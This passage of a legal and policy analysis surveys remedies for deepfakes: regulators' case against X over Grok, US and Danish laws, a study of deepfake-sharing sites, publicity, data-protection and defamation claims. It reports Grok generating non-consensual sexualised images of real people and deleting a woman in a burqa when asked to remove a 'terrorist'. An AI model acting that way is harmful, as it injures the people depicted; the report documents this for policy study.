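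In Australia's best-known case, a civil one, the Federal Court ordered Anthony Rotondo in September 2025 to pay A$343,500 for posting fake sexual images of prominent Australian women on MrDeepfakes. The eSafety Commissioner had sued him in 2023 after he refused to comply with a removal notice, arguing that he did not live in Australia. He also had to pay A$25,000 for contempt because he kept distributing the images after the court ordered him not to.

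Victims don't have to run a regulator's civil case themselves, and it requires less proof than a prosecution. But this case took about two years, and the money goes to the state, not to the women. A penalty of this size is also likely to deter only people with assets in a country where the court can reach them.

### Regulators and the investigation of X

Regulators mostly act against companies. In Britain, Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 about sexualised pictures that users were making with Grok, and opened a formal investigation a week later. It asked whether X had assessed the risk of illegal images and taken them down quickly. These questions concern X's systems, so Ofcom does not have to prove a crime for each picture.

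Ofcom (2026) explained on 3 February that it could not investigate xAI over illegal images made in the standalone Grok app, because of a gap in its powers over chatbots. It could consider action only if the app failed to keep children away from pornography, including fake nudes.

The case against X has advanced slowly:

- In early February, Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026) confirmed that it had issued no contravention notice to X or xAI.
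- On 17 February it announced an audit in which its researchers would test X and Grok from accounts that Ofcom controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).
- On 14 October it narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of reports and complaints.

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that accounts without age checks could sometimes still open pornographic posts, and that X fixed this when Ofcom raised it. Ofcom then set aside the part of the investigation covering duties to protect children, without making findings on it, so that it could finish the rest sooner. It had not yet issued a provisional notice, the document that sets out its case and lets the company reply. It promised another update before the end of the year.

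If Ofcom eventually finds a breach, it can fine X. In the most serious cases it can also ask a court to make payment companies and advertisers withdraw from a site, or to make internet providers block it. Ofcom has said that it does not expect to do this routinely. Narrowing the case was probably sensible, but Ofcom had spent nine months without reaching a provisional view on a burst of images that peaked within days. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites findings reported by Reuters that Grok still made sexualised pictures of people even when users said that the subjects had not consented.

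Other regulators opened parallel inquiries. The European Commission announced one on 26 January. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened an investigation of X and xAI on 3 February.

In the United States, the FTC alleged no violation in its reminder letters because the removal duty had not yet begun. A penalty would require evidence that a platform ignored a valid request after 19 May 2026. The FTC depends on victims for that evidence because it usually learns that a platform has failed to remove a picture only when the person in it complains.

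### Civil suits and the DEFIANCE Act

A civil claim lets a victim control the case and seek compensation, but few can afford one. McGlynn told the committee that a victim needs at least £10,000 to bring a claim through the ordinary English courts. Ministers cited Georgia Harrison, a television personality whose former partner had published a film of them having sex, as proof that civil remedies work. Owen replied in her letter that Harrison had won £200,000 but had received none of it by June 2025. Harrison's case was also famous, and lawyers were eager to take it.

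The committee wanted a cheaper route like the one in several Canadian provinces, where victims can apply online, much as people do over a small unpaid debt, for an order requiring someone to remove or delete an image. Ministers rejected the idea, partly because there was little evidence that British Columbia's scheme worked. That objection was fair, but the government had no better evidence for its own route, in which 95% of recorded cases ended without a charge. A tribunal order would also help with platforms abroad, because it would settle whether the person shown had consented, which a moderator cannot tell from the picture.

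Under the 2022 US federal law, people whose real intimate images are shared without their consent can claim fixed damages of $150,000 without proving their losses. The DEFIANCE Act would explicitly extend this right to victims of fakes, and raise the figure to $250,000 if the images were connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment. The Senate passed the bill in January 2026. It will lapse unless the House passes it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

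Fixed damages would help most against defendants with assets or income. Against a classmate with no money or an anonymous user of a foreign forum, a $150,000 judgment may be worth very little. Suing the company behind the tool avoids that problem, which helps explain why several claimants have sued xAI instead of the users who typed the instructions.

### Whether the supply of images fell

MrDeepfakes closed on 5 May 2025. Its owners announced that a "critical service provider" had withdrawn permanently. Seven days earlier the House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, which the president had said he would sign. Nobody has confirmed that the provider left because of the vote.

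Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, counted weekly activity on three other sites where people shared or requested sexual deepfakes. The counts covered 48 weeks, from November 2024 to September 2025, including 23 after the vote. They treated the vote and the closure as one combined shock because the two came a week apart.

A simple comparison of before and after would mislead, since traffic on such sites rises and falls for many reasons. The researchers therefore used a method called synthetic control. For each deepfake section of a site, they built an estimate of its expected activity from ordinary pornography sections on the same site. Write *Y*<sub>t</sub> for the posts in the deepfake section in week *t*, and *X*<sub>jt</sub> for the posts in ordinary section *j*. The software chooses weights *w*<sub>j</sub>, none negative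 and together adding up to 1, so that the weighted sum of the *X*<sub>jt</sub> follows *Y*<sub>t</sub> as closely as possible before the shock. The estimated effect in each later week is

*Y*<sub>t</sub> − Σ<sub>j</sub> *w*<sub>j</sub>*X*<sub>jt</sub>.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a deepfake section had 1,200 posts a week before the vote, and two ordinary sections had 1,000 and 2,000. Weighting the ordinary sections by 0.8 and 0.2 gives the same 1,200. If the ordinary sections later have 1,100 and 2,100 posts a week, the deepfake section's expected number is 0.8 × 1,100 + 0.2 × 2,100 = 1,300. If it actually has 1,900, the estimated effect is 600 extra posts a week.

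To test whether a gap could be chance, the researchers repeated the calculation for each ordinary section as if it had been the one affected. They then ranked all the sections by how much worse the estimate fitted after the shock than before it. A deepfake section that ranks first of 27 has a p-value of 1/27, or 0.037, the lowest possible with 27 sections.

They named only 4chan, so as not to send visitors to the other two sites:

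| Section and measure | Weekly difference from expected | Rank | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes: posts | +737 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes: newly active contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated": posts | +103 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated": newly active contributors | +11 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes": posts | +17 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
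| Website B, "Celebrities": posts | −65 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, "Adult Requests": posts | +3,294 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |

Some of these gaps are large. Website A's deepfake section received roughly 1,500 posts a week over the whole study, so 737 extra is a lot, and the 4chan gap is about a third of that board's usual traffic. Website B's "AI-generated" section grew by about a tenth. Only the celebrity section fell below its expected level, and not by enough to rule out chance.

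People use the 4chan board to commission images. The researchers read the text of 1,000 opening posts and found that 86.1% asked for a sexual fake of someone. Most of the people named seemed to be private individuals, whom the posters often described as girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that pressure moved the activity around without suppressing it. There is good evidence that the vote and the closure did not reduce sharing on these sites, but much weaker evidence for their claim that the shock caused the increases.

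The timing is one reason for doubt. Activity on Website A began to diverge from its expected level in mid-March, six weeks before the House vote. The researchers reran the analysis from 16 March, a British deadline for platforms to assess their risks, and found a similar gap of 763 posts a week. Users may have been anticipating the American law, reacting to the British one or acting for unrelated reasons. On 4chan, an incident took the site offline from 14 to 25 April, ending three days before the vote, and the requests board may have recovered faster than the others. That board's p-value of 0.100 is also weak evidence, since a board picked at random would rank first of ten 10% of the time.

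Technology is another possible cause. AI image tools were improving throughout 2025, which would have increased the number of deepfakes but had little effect on the ordinary pornography sections used for comparison. The weights cannot correct for a trend that those sections do not share. Some of the gap may therefore reflect improvements in software, and the law might even have slowed a rise that would otherwise have been faster.

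The size of MrDeepfakes supports this explanation. Over its seven years the site collected 48,734 posts, an average of about 130 a week. If all its regular users had moved to Website A and posted at the same rate, they would account for less than a fifth of the 737 extra posts there. MrDeepfakes may have been busier near its end, but migration alone seems too small to explain the increase.

Website B's labels are also a poor guide to abuse. Its "AI-generated" section can include pictures of invented people, which no intimate image law covers. The "Fakes" section is for pictures altered to look like someone else, which is closer to what these laws target. Posts there stayed near the expected level. Users choose these labels, so they may also have relabelled their pictures.

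The study could not test the part of the Act most likely to affect supply, the duty on platforms to remove images, because that duty did not begin until May 2026, more than seven months after the last week in the data. The criminal offence took effect on 19 May 2025, but no federal court had convicted anyone under it by the end of the study. The study therefore measured the response to the vote on the Act, its signing and the loss of one site, before users could see any enforcement.

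Website A may not change much even now. It ignores both copyright notices and Take It Down requests, and its registration and hosting records point to Belize. Website B seems to remove material when asked and keeps a list of more than 700 sites, models and publishers whose material it will not host. On 4chan, posts disappear within days, often before anyone could process a removal request. Ofcom has fined 4chan, which disputes the regulator's authority over it.

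Earlier closures had similar results. MrDeepfakes opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfake forum in 2018. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also compare the case with 2018 US laws against online sex trafficking, after which two large advertising sites stopped operating. Within months, commercial sex advertisements had increased sharply and sites outside US jurisdiction had gained visitors.

### Deterrence and the other aims

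Deterrence depends more on the likelihood of punishment than on its severity, and punishment is unlikely. If one victim in four goes to the police, a man who shares an intimate image in England has about a 1.2% chance of being charged, at the charge rate in Jones's data. One in four may be too high for fakes, since many victims never see them. Doubling the maximum sentence would not change the chance of a charge, but raising every force's charge rate to Cheshire's would roughly double it.

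Deterrence is only one reason to have these laws. Owen told ministers that the main purpose of civil remedies is removal and redress, including for victims who do not want to involve the police. She said ministers were using the wrong standard when they doubted that civil remedies would deter offenders better than the criminal law.

Removal has the best record of any of these aims. SWGfL's *Revenge Porn Helpline Annual Report 2025* says that from 2015 to 2025 the British helpline took about 85,000 reports and asked platforms to remove 450,000 images, 90% of which came down. About 45,000 images remain online, presumably on the sites least willing to cooperate. The helpline did most of this work before any 48-hour removal duty existed, so the removal rate is due more to persistent staff and cooperative platforms than to statutes.

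A law can also help by making clear that the conduct is a crime. Millar told MPs that one of the biggest obstacles for the police was that the image itself was not unlawful, so officers had no power to take it down. Once making or sharing a fake is a crime, a victim can tell a school, an employer or a platform that it is one without waiting for a conviction. Britain's removal duty is based directly on the criminal definition. In the 11 police forces that could count them, recorded threats to share images rose by 344% between the year to June 2022 and the year to June 2025. This was partly because police began recording them properly, and perhaps also because more women knew that a threat was a crime.

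How much a victim benefits from knowing that the law is on her side depends on what happens when she reports a fake. If an officer tells her that nothing can be done, she may trust the police less than before. The same officers would handle any new offence covering other alterations of a person's likeness, and they would face a harder question of consent and usually a less obvious injury. Legislators could provide for the removal of such edits and for compensation to the person shown without requiring a report to the police first.

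## Laws on likeness, voice and personal data

Some laws protect a person's face, voice or reputation whatever the picture shows. Suppose Ben, the student who posted the fake nude of Chloe, instead takes her clothed holiday photograph, uses an ordinary AI editor to make her look forty kilos heavier, and posts the result on the same forum without comment. No intimate image law applies. Whether she has another claim depends mainly on what the local law protects, which may be the market value of her likeness, her control over it, or her right not to be falsely portrayed.

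### Denmark's right against realistic imitations

Denmark has gone furthest towards a general right. In June 2025 nine parties agreed to protect everyone against the sharing of realistic digital imitations. Kulturministeriet, the culture ministry, published the text. Visser (2026), in *The Dutch and Danish proposals for legislation on deepfakes*, dates the first draft to 7 July 2025 and compares it with a similar proposal by a Dutch member of parliament. The European Commission gave its opinion on the Danish text on 3 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Ministers missed their planned start date of 1 July 2026. On 8 October the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, put a new bill before parliament and hoped it would take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026).

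The Danish Ministry of Culture's *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, the earlier version that Denmark sent to the Commission, gives the fullest account of how the right would work. A new section 73a would forbid making a realistic, digitally generated imitation of a person's physical characteristics, including appearance, voice and movements, available to the public without that person's consent. The right would belong to everyone, famous or not, Danish or foreign, and last until 50 years after death. Whoever publishes the imitation would have to prove consent, whereas prosecutors in intimate image cases have to prove that it was missing. Intent would not matter, so someone who shared a fake carelessly would also break the rule.

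"Realistic" means that people could confuse the imitation with a genuine picture or recording of the person. The ministry says this excludes a digital portrait that looks like a painting, or a face built into an alien or an otherwise lifelike figure with neon green skin and pink eyes. Discreet fangs or elf ears are less clear, because a viewer might overlook them. Oddly, the test allows turning a man's skin green but may not allow turning it from white to brown.

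Ben's edit would probably qualify. The ministry counts anything made with technology as digitally generated, including images made with simple editing tools, and its notes mention the manipulation of existing pictures. A defendant could still argue that Chloe's face in the picture is her own and that he imitated nothing. That argument is stronger if the edit changes only her clothes than if it changes her body. If the edit made her unrecognisable, she would have no claim.

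A clear label usually defeats the claim, because it removes the confusion. Stampe told B.T. that someone had turned a photograph from her profile into a video in which she seemed to speak. She found it deeply intrusive to see her face and body manipulated, even if the word "satire" appeared at the end or the video was on a satire page. That video might well be lawful under the ministry's draft. However, the draft's notes say the joke should be clear from both the pictures and the sound, since many people watch with the sound off, so a caption that appears only at the end might not be enough.

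The right has exceptions for satire and for news. Section 73a would not apply to an imitation that is mainly caricature, parody, criticism of power or similar, unless it is misinformation that seriously endangers other people's rights or essential interests. The ministry's example of such misinformation is a lifelike fake of a police chief urging people to take the law into their own hands. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) describes the same satire exception in the October bill. News organisations could reproduce an imitation that others had already published if readers needed to see it to understand current events.

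Nobody would go to prison or pay a fine for breaking section 73a. Stones Law's *Denmark political parties agree to protect Danes against deepfakes* explains that Denmark's general civil rules would govern compensation, so Chloe would have to show what she had lost because of the picture or how it had wronged her. Performers would be better protected by a separate section, which forbids publishing realistic digital imitations of their performances without their consent. Anyone who did so intentionally or carelessly would owe the performer a reasonable fee for the use as well as damages. A court could order either kind of imitation removed from a site.

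The draft's main purpose is to get pictures taken down without going to court. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) explains that it is meant to give people a legal basis for using the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs how platforms handle illegal content. *A new sense of self*, an article by the patent and trademark firm Dennemeyer, points out that the Act already lets anyone report content they consider illegal. Chloe's difficulty has been that an unflattering edit is not clearly illegal, and Section 73a would settle that. The Digital Services Act sets no deadline in hours. Unlike the American Take It Down Act, however, it requires platforms to give reasons to users whose posts they remove, and it requires larger platforms to hear those users' complaints.

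### Danish, French and Italian crimes

Danish criminal law already covers some of these edits. Section 264e of the Criminal Code, on identity theft, punishes anyone who uses another person's name, picture or other details to improperly manipulate that person's appearance and then shares the result. The material need not be sexual, and the maximum sentence is six months in prison. Among the laws of these countries, this section comes closest to an offence of altering someone's identity.

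The word "improperly" limits the offence. According to the ministry's draft, parody, art and sharing in a purely private setting may all be proper, and artists have more freedom with famous people than with private ones. Victims generally have to bring the prosecution themselves, though the public prosecutor can take some cases on request. These limits help explain why ministers wanted a second rule. Chloe could try to prosecute Ben now, but she would have to show that he acted intentionally and improperly, and a platform could not easily decide either point from her complaint.

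France has a broader crime, which covers spreading AI-made pictures or sound of a person without consent, unless the content is obviously artificial or labelled (European Commission's IP Helpdesk, *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes*, 2026). Italy added offences for unlawfully spreading AI-generated or AI-altered content in 2025. English law has no general right in one's own likeness. A celebrity can sue a shop that misleads customers into thinking she endorsed its T-shirts, as Rihanna successfully did, but Chloe has no endorsement to protect and would have to rely on data protection or defamation.

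### American publicity rights

American law on likeness began with the case of Abigail Roberson, an ordinary teenager whose portrait a flour company had printed on 25,000 advertising posters without asking her. New York's highest court ruled against her in 1902. The next year, legislators passed a statute, still in force, that lets people sue over the use of their name or picture for advertising or trade. Most states now recognise some form of this claim, usually called the right of publicity.

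The right of publicity applies to commercial use. California's statute covers anyone who knowingly uses a person's name, voice, photograph or likeness on products or in advertising without consent. It provides at least $750 in damages, plus the profits from the use, and the loser pays the winner's legal fees. The minimum helps people whose likeness has no market value. In 2011 a federal judge accepted that ordinary Facebook users could have a claim when the company showed their "likes" to friends as advertisements, because a friend's recommendation is worth money to an advertiser. Ben isn't selling anything, so Chloe has no such claim against him. She would have a strong claim against a gym that used his edit as a "before" picture.

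In July 2025, a judge in New York applied the old statute to cloned voices. Two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, had recorded scripts for anonymous clients who told them the recordings were for research or internal tests. They later heard what they took to be copies of their voices and traced them to Lovo, a company that sells AI-generated speech. The judge dismissed most of their copyright and trademark claims but let the claims under the New York statute go ahead. This early ruling did not decide whether Lovo broke the law, but it shows that people who are not famous can use the 1903 statute to sue over AI copies of their voices.

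Tennessee's 2024 Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act covers more than commercial use. It gives every individual a property right in their name, photograph, voice and likeness, and defines "voice" to include a simulation. People are liable if they make someone's voice or likeness available to the public knowing that the person has not authorised it, or if they distribute software whose main purpose is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without permission. News, commentary, satire and parody are exempt to the extent that the First Amendment protects them. Record companies can sue on behalf of artists under exclusive contract, which suggests that they asked for the law.

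Read literally, Tennessee's ELVIS Act would apply to Ben because he published Chloe's likeness knowing that she had not agreed. It would apply equally if he had posted her original holiday photograph, so the alteration makes no difference to the claim. That reading would also cover a great deal of ordinary social media, and the First Amendment would probably require a narrower one.

The proposed federal NO FAKES Act, which members of Congress reintroduced in April 2025, would give every individual a right over "digital replicas", meaning highly realistic computer-made versions of their voice or appearance. The definition covers recordings in which the person never appeared, and also genuine ones if someone has "materially altered" their fundamental character. Platforms would have to take down unauthorised replicas after notice, and an individual who made one public would owe at least $5,000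 for each work. The bill exempts news, documentaries, criticism and parody within limits.

The main question for edits like Ben's would be how much alteration counts as material. Sponsors had singers and actors in mind, and it's easy to tell when someone has changed the fundamental character of a performance. A holiday snapshot has no such character, although a lawyer for Chloe could argue that the edit turned a picture of her body into a picture of somebody else's.

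### China's consent rule

China regulates the editing itself through its rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for AI-generated and AI-altered media, which took effect in January 2023. A company that offers editing of biometric information such as faces and voices must prompt its users to tell the person whose information they are editing and to get that person's separate consent. "Separate" means that the person agrees to this particular use, so a line in an app's general terms is not enough.

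The rule applies whether or not the person is famous, whether the result is sexual or flattering, and whether or not anyone publishes it. It clearly covers changing the skin colour or age of someone's face. It fits other changes badly, since a wheelchair or a headscarf is not biometric information, and Ben's editor might have altered Chloe's body without changing her face.

The company only has to prompt the user, so Ben could tick the box and carry on. According to the IP Helpdesk's survey, China emphasises labelling and reducing the risk that users will mistake synthetic content for real content. Regulators enforce these duties against the provider. To seek compensation, Chloe would use China's Civil Code, which forbids infringing someone's portrait rights by forging their image with information technology, and protects voices similarly.

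A personal data claim can succeed where a likeness claim fails, as in a 2024 Beijing Internet Court case. A face-swapping app had used a woman's videos as templates, letting customers put their own faces on her body. The court found no violation of her portrait right, because viewers could no longer recognise her once her face was gone. But it found that the company had unlawfully processed her personal information, since it had to handle her face to remove it. Data law may therefore protect people whose bodies appear in face swaps better than a likeness right does.

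### Data protection and false pictures

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), personal data means any information relating to an identifiable person. An altered face qualifies if people can still tell whose it is. The Danish draft applies the same test to imitations of a voice or appearance. False information can also be personal data. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that the extra restrictions on sensitive data, such as data revealing race, religion or health, apply even if the data is wrong. An edit that gives a woman a headscarf or an illness she doesn't have might therefore count as sensitive data about her, though nobody seems to have tested this with an image.

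The person shown can ask for correction of inaccurate data or, in many cases, for its erasure. Correction makes little sense for a picture, because correcting Ben's edit would mean restoring the original photograph, which Chloe may not want on the forum either. She needs erasure, and she has a strong case for it because Ben has no good reason to process her data. Someone who labels an edit as satire has a stronger defence, because a caricature is not inaccurate for its purpose.

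The GDPR does not cover purely personal or household activity, so sending an altered image to one friend is probably exempt. Posting it on a public forum is not, because the Court of Justice of the EU has long held that the exemption does not cover publication to an unlimited audience. Member states must also reconcile data protection with journalism, art and other expression, and they do so in different ways. Complaining to a data protection authority is free. Authorities can fine companies up to 4% of worldwide turnover, and the person affected can claim compensation for proven distress.

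In *Russmedia*, decided on 2 December 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held the operator of a Romanian classified site responsible under the GDPR for an advertisement someone had posted there. The advertisement falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and phone number. The site removed it within an hour of her complaint, but others had already copied it. The Court held that, before publishing such an advertisement, the operator should have identified the sensitive data and checked that the advertiser was the person shown or had her explicit consent. The operator could not rely on the EU's protection for companies that merely host other people's content.

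The photographs in *Russmedia* were real, and only the claim about the woman pictured was false. The ruling did not depend on a body part being visible, which makes it more useful for regulating non-sexual edits. It is uncertain how far the ruling extends beyond advertisements. Courts may confine it to sites that organise advertisements for profit, because a social network could hardly operate if it had to check the consent of everyone in every sensitive post before publication. In Britain, where data law closely resembles the GDPR, the Information Commissioner's Office is investigating X and xAI. That investigation may show what a regulator expects of companies that provide AI tools as well as those that run platforms.

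### Defamation and false light

Defamation law protects reputation. The person suing must generally show that the defendant published something false about her that would make other people think less of her, and in England that it caused or was likely to cause serious harm. A lifelike fake of Chloe stealing from a shop would meet that test.

In *Burton v. Crowell* (1936), a US appeals court let a horseman sue for libel over a photograph in a cigarette advertisement. A trick of the camera made a strap on his saddle look like a grotesque part of his body. Nobody could have believed it, but the judges held that exposing a man to ridicule was enough. Later American libel law has required a false statement of fact, so a modern court might decide otherwise. The House of Lords reached a harsher result in *Charleston v News Group Newspapers* (1995), where two soap actors sued over a tabloid's pictures,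 taken from a computer game, of their faces on near-naked bodies in sexual poses. The actors lost because anyone who read the article would learn that the pictures were fakes, and the court disregarded people who saw only the pictures and the headline.

Defamation law is particularly ill-suited to altered traits. Ben has falsely shown Chloe to be heavier than she is, but a court that awarded her damages would be accepting that being heavy is shameful. Judges in the American South once treated it as defamatory to call a white person Black, and modern courts rightly reject that reasoning. In 2012 a New York appeals court abandoned the rule that falsely calling someone gay was automatically defamatory. As courts become fairer about race or disability, defamation law gives less help to people whose race or disability has been falsified.

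The American claim of false light avoids part of this problem. It covers publicity that gives a false impression of someone, if a reasonable person would find the impression highly offensive and the defendant knew it was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. The impression need not harm the person's reputation. A man shown in a racial costume he never wore could argue that the picture misrepresents him, without claiming that any race is inferior.

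A false light claim requires publicity, which means reaching the public at large, so a picture passed around an office may not qualify. Several states refuse to recognise the claim because it overlaps with defamation and threatens free speech. Minnesota's Supreme Court rejected it in 1998 but accepted three other privacy claims, in a case about a naked photograph that shop staff had circulated. Even in a state that recognises false light, a court might not find it highly offensive, as the claim requires, to make someone look forty kilos heavier.

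### The EU's labelling duty

The EU's AI Act, as Fedorczyk quotes it, defines a deep fake as AI-generated or manipulated content that resembles existing people, places or events and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". The definition does not mention sex or consent, so it covers altering a person's traits as well as inventing a speech for them, provided the result looks genuine.

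Article 50 imposes two duties, which apply from 2 August 2026 according to the Danish draft. A company that provides a generator must mark its output in machine-readable form, and anyone who uses the generator to make a deep fake must disclose that the content is artificial. The marking duty exempts standard editing that does not substantially change the picture or its meaning, such as removing red-eye. For evidently artistic or satirical work, the disclosure duty is limited to a notice that does not spoil the work.

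Neither duty in Article 50 gives the person shown a right she can enforce, so she cannot use the article to demand removal or compensation. A professional who labels the picture honestly has complied even if she asked him not to make it. The second duty also does not cover people who use AI for personal, non-professional reasons, such as Ben. Apart from its ban on nudification tools, the Act's rules on deep fakes protect viewers rather than the people shown.

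The labelling duty and the Danish right partly complement each other. A label that satisfies the AI Act will often take a picture outside section 73a, so the Danish right would apply mainly to unlabelled fakes, many of them made by private individuals whom Article 50 does not cover. People hurt by a labelled fake are left without a remedy.

| Law | Protects someone unknown | Covers an altered trait | Effect of a clear label | Who may have to pay |
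|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark's section 73a, as drafted | Yes | Probably, if she is still recognisable | Usually ends the claim | The publisher, under general civil rules |
| California's publicity statute | Yes, from $750 | Only in advertising or on products | None | The advertiser or seller |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Yes | Yes, but alteration is irrelevant | Little | The publisher, or the maker of a dedicated tool |
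| China's consent rule | Yes | Faces and voices | None | The editing service, to the regulator |
| GDPR | Yes | Yes, if she is identifiable | Weakens a complaint about accuracy | Whoever controls the data |
| Defamation | Yes | Only if the change lowers her reputation | Usually ends the claim | The publisher |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Gives nobody a claim | Yes, if it looks genuine | Satisfies the duty | The toolmaker or professional user, to the regulator |

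### Selling the right, satire, news and cost

Critics of likeness rights worry most that people will sign those rights away. Copyright exists so that owners can license and sell, and a young actor or a user clicking through an app's terms may sell for very little. Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del* (2025), a question from a parliamentary committee, put this criticism to the Danish minister. It cited the copyright scholar Bernt Hugenholtz, who supports the aim but thinks copyright is the wrong legal framework. The ministry's draft defends using the Copyright Act on the ground that the Act already governs much of the material people use to make imitations.

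The Danish text protects people from signing away their likeness better than its place in copyright law suggests. Consent must be specific and informed, and a person can withdraw it at any time for future publications. The ministry also kept ordinary people's likenesses out of collective licensing, under which an organisation grants permission on behalf of many rightsholders at once. However, people can still transfer the right to use an imitation by contract, and contract law determines the consequences if they change their minds. The NO FAKES Act would limit a living adult's licence to ten years and require a reasonably specific description of the uses. Since 2025, California has refused to enforce certain vague contract terms on digital replicas if the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union. These limits matter more than whether a statute calls the right property, since people can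 also sign away a bare right of consent with one careless click.

The think tank Justitia objected that "misinformation" has no clear definition in Danish law, so excluding it from the satire exception could leave comedians unsure what they may publish. Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del* records another question that raised this point and asked whether the government had documented any case of a deepfake threatening Danish democracy. Stampe gave B.T. one example, the politician Karsten Hønge, whose likeness people had misused in hundreds of fake posts about Greenland. She accepted that the line would be difficult to draw and said the courts would have to draw it.

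But most disputes will never reach a court. A platform employee will look at a clip of a minister saying something absurd and decide whether it endangers anyone's essential interests, with every reason to remove it. The Danish rule carries no criminal penalties, so it is less frightening for satirists than the French one, and their right to complain to the platform gives them some protection. Even so, Justitia's objection seems right. The ministry's own examples concern incitement, fraud and accusations of crime, and parliament could list those instead of using a word as loose as "misinformation".

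The news exceptions are less controversial but may be too narrow. Under the Danish draft, a newspaper may show a fake only if the picture is a necessary part of the report. Editors and lawyers will disagree about what is necessary, and a report that a fake exists is much less useful if readers cannot see which one it is.

The last objection is that a legal right is worth little if people can't afford to sue. Bringing an intimate image claim in England costs an estimated £10,000. If a claim over a holiday photograph altered to make someone look heavier cost about as much, the damages would rarely cover it. California's $750 minimum would pay for little of a lawyer's time, though a winner also recovers her legal fees. Fixed damages such as those in the NO FAKES Act would help people sue companies, but they would also let a rich public figure threaten a teenager over a joke.

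Denmark's approach aims to make a lawsuit unnecessary, and data protection law similarly lets people complain to a regulator for free. That seems the right priority for edits like Ben's, where Chloe mainly wants the picture removed. But it depends on platforms and regulators acting on complaints about pictures that look harmless to a stranger, and they have been slow to act even on pictures that look harmful.

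## Applying the record to changes of race, age, body, religion or disability

A platform will remove an edit that looks harmless to strangers only if someone can explain why it hurts, and legislators need a similar explanation before they extend the law. Researchers have documented the harm of fake nudes in some detail, but they have done much less work on changes of race, age, body, religion or disability. The evidence on those changes consists of a few surveys, some work on face filters and incidents that reporters happened to notice.

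### Evidence of harm

Brigham and colleagues (2024), in *Violation of my body*, asked 315 people in the United States to imagine that someone had made a deepfake of them without permission. The scenarios varied in who had made it, why, and whether it showed the person performing a sexual act, playing a sport or saying something. Respondents strongly opposed making such deepfakes and opposed sharing them even more. They objected most to sexual deepfakes but also objected to nonsexual ones.

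In surveys by Kugler and Pace, American adults judged non-sexual deepfakes much less harshly if the video was labeled or did not show something defamatory, such as illegal drug use. Labels did not make them more lenient toward sexual deepfakes. Kugler and Pace infer that American law can probably deal with non-pornographic deepfakes only through defamation, which is poorly suited to altered traits.

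Both surveys concerned invented behaviour. Nobody seems to have run a comparable one on changes to skin colour, body or religion, and the results may not transfer. A viewer may doubt a video of a friend taking drugs but has no reason to doubt a slightly darker face. American averages may also not hold in other countries. In *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026), participants described how people blame and judge women for deepfakes even when they know the content is fake, so a label would do little to help those women.

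Studies of face filters are less direct evidence, because most people apply filters to themselves. *Racial Bias in the Beautyverse* (2022) examines eight popular Instagram filters, which earlier work had found to make faces of different races look more alike. *Has the Virtualization of the Face Changed Facial Perception?* (2023) cites evidence that people who see many distorted faces change their idea of an average face. Neither finding concerns consent, but they suggest a problem for toolmakers, since someone who asks an editor only for a nicer portrait may also get narrower features or lighter skin.

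The best-documented incident began in January 2026, when federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, over a protest in a church in Saint Paul, Minnesota. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem's account posted a photograph of the arrest, and the White House then posted a realistic version altered to show Levy Armstrong in tears (Fortune, 2026). EFF, an American digital rights group, says the edit also darkened her skin and rearranged her features. Her lawyer, who saw the arrest, told The Intercept (2026) that she had been calm. The picture had no label, and an official responded to critics with "The memes will continue", according to NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist*.

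Levy Armstrong called the image "grotesque" in IBTimes UK's *ICE Protester Defamed by White House with AI-Generated Photo* and compared it to racist propaganda of the Jim Crow era. A viewer who did not know that history and had not seen the original would have seen only a woman crying. Her critics and supporters could compare the two versions because Noem had published the original. Google's watermark detector was less useful because it first indicated that someone had used Google's AI tools, then produced different results in later tests.

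Some Grok users alter people's bodies as well as their clothes. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, sampled 2 million public conversations with the chatbot between 19 February and 27 March 2026, weeks after X had promised to stop it from putting real people in revealing clothing. Grok produced a picture in about 50,000 of them, and about 1,500 of those pictures (3%) were non-consensual sexualised images of real people. Users enlarged a body part in 10.3% of these cases and changed facial features in 5.1%, or roughly 150 and 75 conversations. The researchers classified only the sexualised pictures, so the study does not show how often users changed someone's race, age or weight in the other 97%.

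Other incidents concern disability and religion. 404 Media's *People Are Using AI to Create Influencers With Down Syndrome* traced a network of Instagram accounts that took real creators' videos, used AI to alter the creators' faces so they appeared to have Down syndrome, and sent viewers to adult sites. *The disturbing TikTok trend sexualising fake Down syndrome faces using AI filters* (Fabiani, 2025) described similar clips on TikTok. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, found that Grok deleted visibly Muslim people from photographs when users asked it to remove a "terrorist". In a picture taken on a bus, the user had not indicated anyone, and Grok selected a woman in a burqa to delete.

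These reports show that the abuse happens and deeply hurts some of its targets, but they aren't reliable evidence of how common it is, because reporters look for shocking examples.

### Harm that depends on caption and audience

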